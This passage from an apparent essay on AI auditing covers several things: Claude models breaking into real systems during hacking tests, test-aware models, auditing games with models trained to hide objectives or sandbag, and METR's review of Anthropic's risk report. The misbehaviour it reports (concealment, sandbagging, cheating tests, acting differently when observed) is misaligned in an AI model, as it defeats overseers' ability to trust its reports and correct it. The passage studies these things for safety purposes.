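The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but the automated tests that missed FFmpeg's old flaw were not.

Suppose one in 10,000 uses of a model is of a kind the tests never include, and the model fails in a tenth of those cases. It will then fail 10,000 times in a billion uses, more than three times the limit that a million tests without a failure seemed to establish. The gap between the tests and actual use may also grow after release, as people find new uses for the model and attackers look for its weak points.

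A search through a model's past behaviour can have the same kind of gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

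Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026 by scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped assemble the set had left some records out. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident in the omitted records.

The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and flagged only the same four incidents as serious. This is reassuring about the breadth of the search, but four incidents are too few to estimate its recall well. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four came from tests by the same outside company, so the search may be worse at finding other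 kinds of incident.

### When the model recognises a test

In recent system cards, the reports published about new models, developers describe models that show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It doesn't have to involve deception. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks the scenario isn't real.

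In either case, the tests no longer show how the model behaves in real use. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 10,000 of a million clean tests reveal anything about its behaviour elsewhere. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Even that is optimistic, because the most revealing tests may be the easiest to recognise. For example, a model may recognise a test because it offers an obvious chance to steal the model's own weights. If the model recognises every test, running more of them doesn't help.

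*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the same argument about attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and recommends that auditors also examine activations. They would train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has information that it could use to behave differently in the two settings.

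A probe that can distinguish tests from real conversations doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe may be detecting harmless differences between the two, such as length. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it can't detect. Researchers can get better evidence by altering the activations that seem to represent "this is a test" and repeating the test. If the model's behaviour gets much worse, its good results depended on recognising the test.

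### Teams that searched for a planted objective

Researchers test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to give whatever answers its training process would score highly, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

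The difference suggests that access matters a lot, but only one of the four teams was limited to messages, and it may have failed for other reasons. The successful teams also had the training data, so their success doesn't show that someone could find a hidden objective from the weights alone.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team built ten models and another tried to tell which were sandbagging. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that the auditors couldn't tell by sending the models messages. Taylor and colleagues write that ten models and one auditing team were too few to give a reliable detection rate. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

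AI auditors can repeat an auditing game with the same model because they can start afresh each time, whereas people already know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic reports in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that one AI auditor it developed found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues gave AI auditors a much larger set of models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of a model for each. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents that described it. They also trained all 56 models not to admit the behaviour, using a more effective method for half of them.

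The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a helper that had the target continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a helper that had the target write a user's next message | 53.2% |
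| The same, plus a helper that wrote the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same, plus altered activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Auditors who only talked to the model rarely noticed this. When a helper had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the auditor then found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts.

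Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on the targets trained more strongly against confessing. The attempt to make targets more honest did the most harm. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditors wasted time investigating them.

Sometimes the auditors had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads activations showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. This supports Christiano's view of checking,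 but finding a flaw to point out may be harder than confirming it.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target model. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with one type of model and 22.2% with another, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for 163 models with planted biases in medical tasks. Auditors found biases about race most often and about age least often. They also did much better when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A method that works on models that mention their flaws may therefore fail on models that don't.

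### Planted flaws and natural ones

These percentages do not measure what share of accidental flaws an audit would find. Planted flaws may be easier to find, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations. A flaw that developed throughout training might be spread more widely. Auditors in these experiments also know that there is a flaw to find.

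In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were specially trained not to disclose their flaws, whereas a natural flaw may be easy to see. Anthropic's auditing agent found some natural behaviours in the company's Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift into spiritual talk in long conversations, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Experiments that test only flawed models also can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound one. Liu and Yang (2026) included sound models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as treating an established risk factor as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times. It could query the models only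 for predictions, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, but it also reported many other problems. Each model had at most one planted flaw, yet the audits averaged about eleven reports that a program could check, or 1,089 in total. Of these, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count, though 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't there.

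Access to the weights made almost no difference in this experiment. For two of the sound models, both neural networks, Liu and Yang also let the auditor read the weights. The auditor's simplified description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% without the weights. But these models had only 25 inputs, so the auditor could explore them thoroughly by asking for predictions. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three types of flaw found all 24. Nobody can explore a language model's possible inputs that thoroughly, or list its possible flaws in advance.

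### Keeping track of the situations tested

A random sample of ordinary use includes few risky situations. Suppose an AI system that helps run a business faces conflicting instructions with nobody watching once in 100,000 uses. A million random tests would include that situation about ten times. Even if the system passed all ten, its failure rate in that situation could plausibly be as high as 26%.

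Chip designers have a similar problem, because many faults appear only when several unusual events coincide, and a company can't easily repair a chip after selling it. They use a method called coverage-driven verification, which makers of self-driving cars have since adopted:

1. Engineers list the ways in which situations can differ, such as weather, type of road and behaviour of other drivers, with the possible values of each.
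2. They combine these into categories, such as heavy rain at a pedestrian crossing.
3. A program generates random tests and records which categories each one belongs to.
4. Another program checks whether the system behaved correctly.
5. The engineers aim new tests at categories with few tests or many failures, and revise the list when they discover something it leaves out.

Testing every combination of conditions is impossible. If situations differ in ten ways, with five possible values each, there are almost ten million combinations. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them. About 75,000 evenly spread tests would therefore cover each pair 3,000 times. If none failed, the failure rate for each pair would probably be below one in 1,000, averaged over the values of the other eight variables. The tests could still miss a flaw that appears only when three particular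 values occur together.

Yoav Hollander, an engineer who co-originated the method, now proposes to use it for AI. After AI models had caused several security incidents, he suggested in Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026; "V&V" stands for verification and validation) that developers respond with a "rewind-fix-check loop". They would go back to an earlier version of the model, correct the problem and check the result. A record of the situations tested would help with the check, because developers could see whether the correction also worked in related situations and whether it had made others worse.

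The method reveals some omissions. If the people who tested binary search had listed array length as something that varies, with values up to the largest possible, they would have seen that nobody had tried an array of a billion entries. But the method can't reveal a variation that the testers never listed. A delivery robot once blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing by standing still, and testers who assumed that a stationary robot is safe would have had no category for that.

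Even full coverage doesn't help much if the model recognises the tests. Developers can also vary how realistic the tests are, and treat it as a warning if the model fails more often as they become more lifelike. This works only if some of the tests are realistic enough to fool the model. Hollander (2025) calls his broader plan for verifying advanced AI no silver bullet, and lists strategic deception among the problems it leaves unsolved.

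### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic brought many kinds of evidence together to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers a severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, to be very unlikely. The company gives four reasons:

- Its experience with earlier models suggests that this is unlikely.
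- So does its experience with training processes that it deliberately designed to produce bad results.
- The particular way it trained these models was somewhat unlikely to cause such a misalignment.
- Its tests and inspections of the models make one unlikely.

These four reasons are each moderately strong, but they may not add up to a strong case because the same problem could undermine more than one of them. For instance, if Anthropic's methods had failed to detect misalignment in earlier models, both its experience with those models and its tests of the new ones would have falsely reassured the company. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR (2026) had warned in March, in a review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness could weaken the company's assessment.

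In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's argument. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

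That doubt matters because a clean result is informative only if a misaligned model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and sound models always pass the assessment. A pass lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the assessment misses 5% of misaligned models, but only to about 8% if it misses 80% of them. Nobody knows which miss rate is closer to the truth for natural misalignment.

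The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound, but it holds only until models improve. It also relies on capability tests, which a model could distort by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Anthropic considers strong hidden capabilities unlikely, though it says it may have underestimated them.

The METR review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions during the process. They did the work before Anthropic announced greater access for outside evaluators, so they couldn't examine the models or rerun the company's tests.
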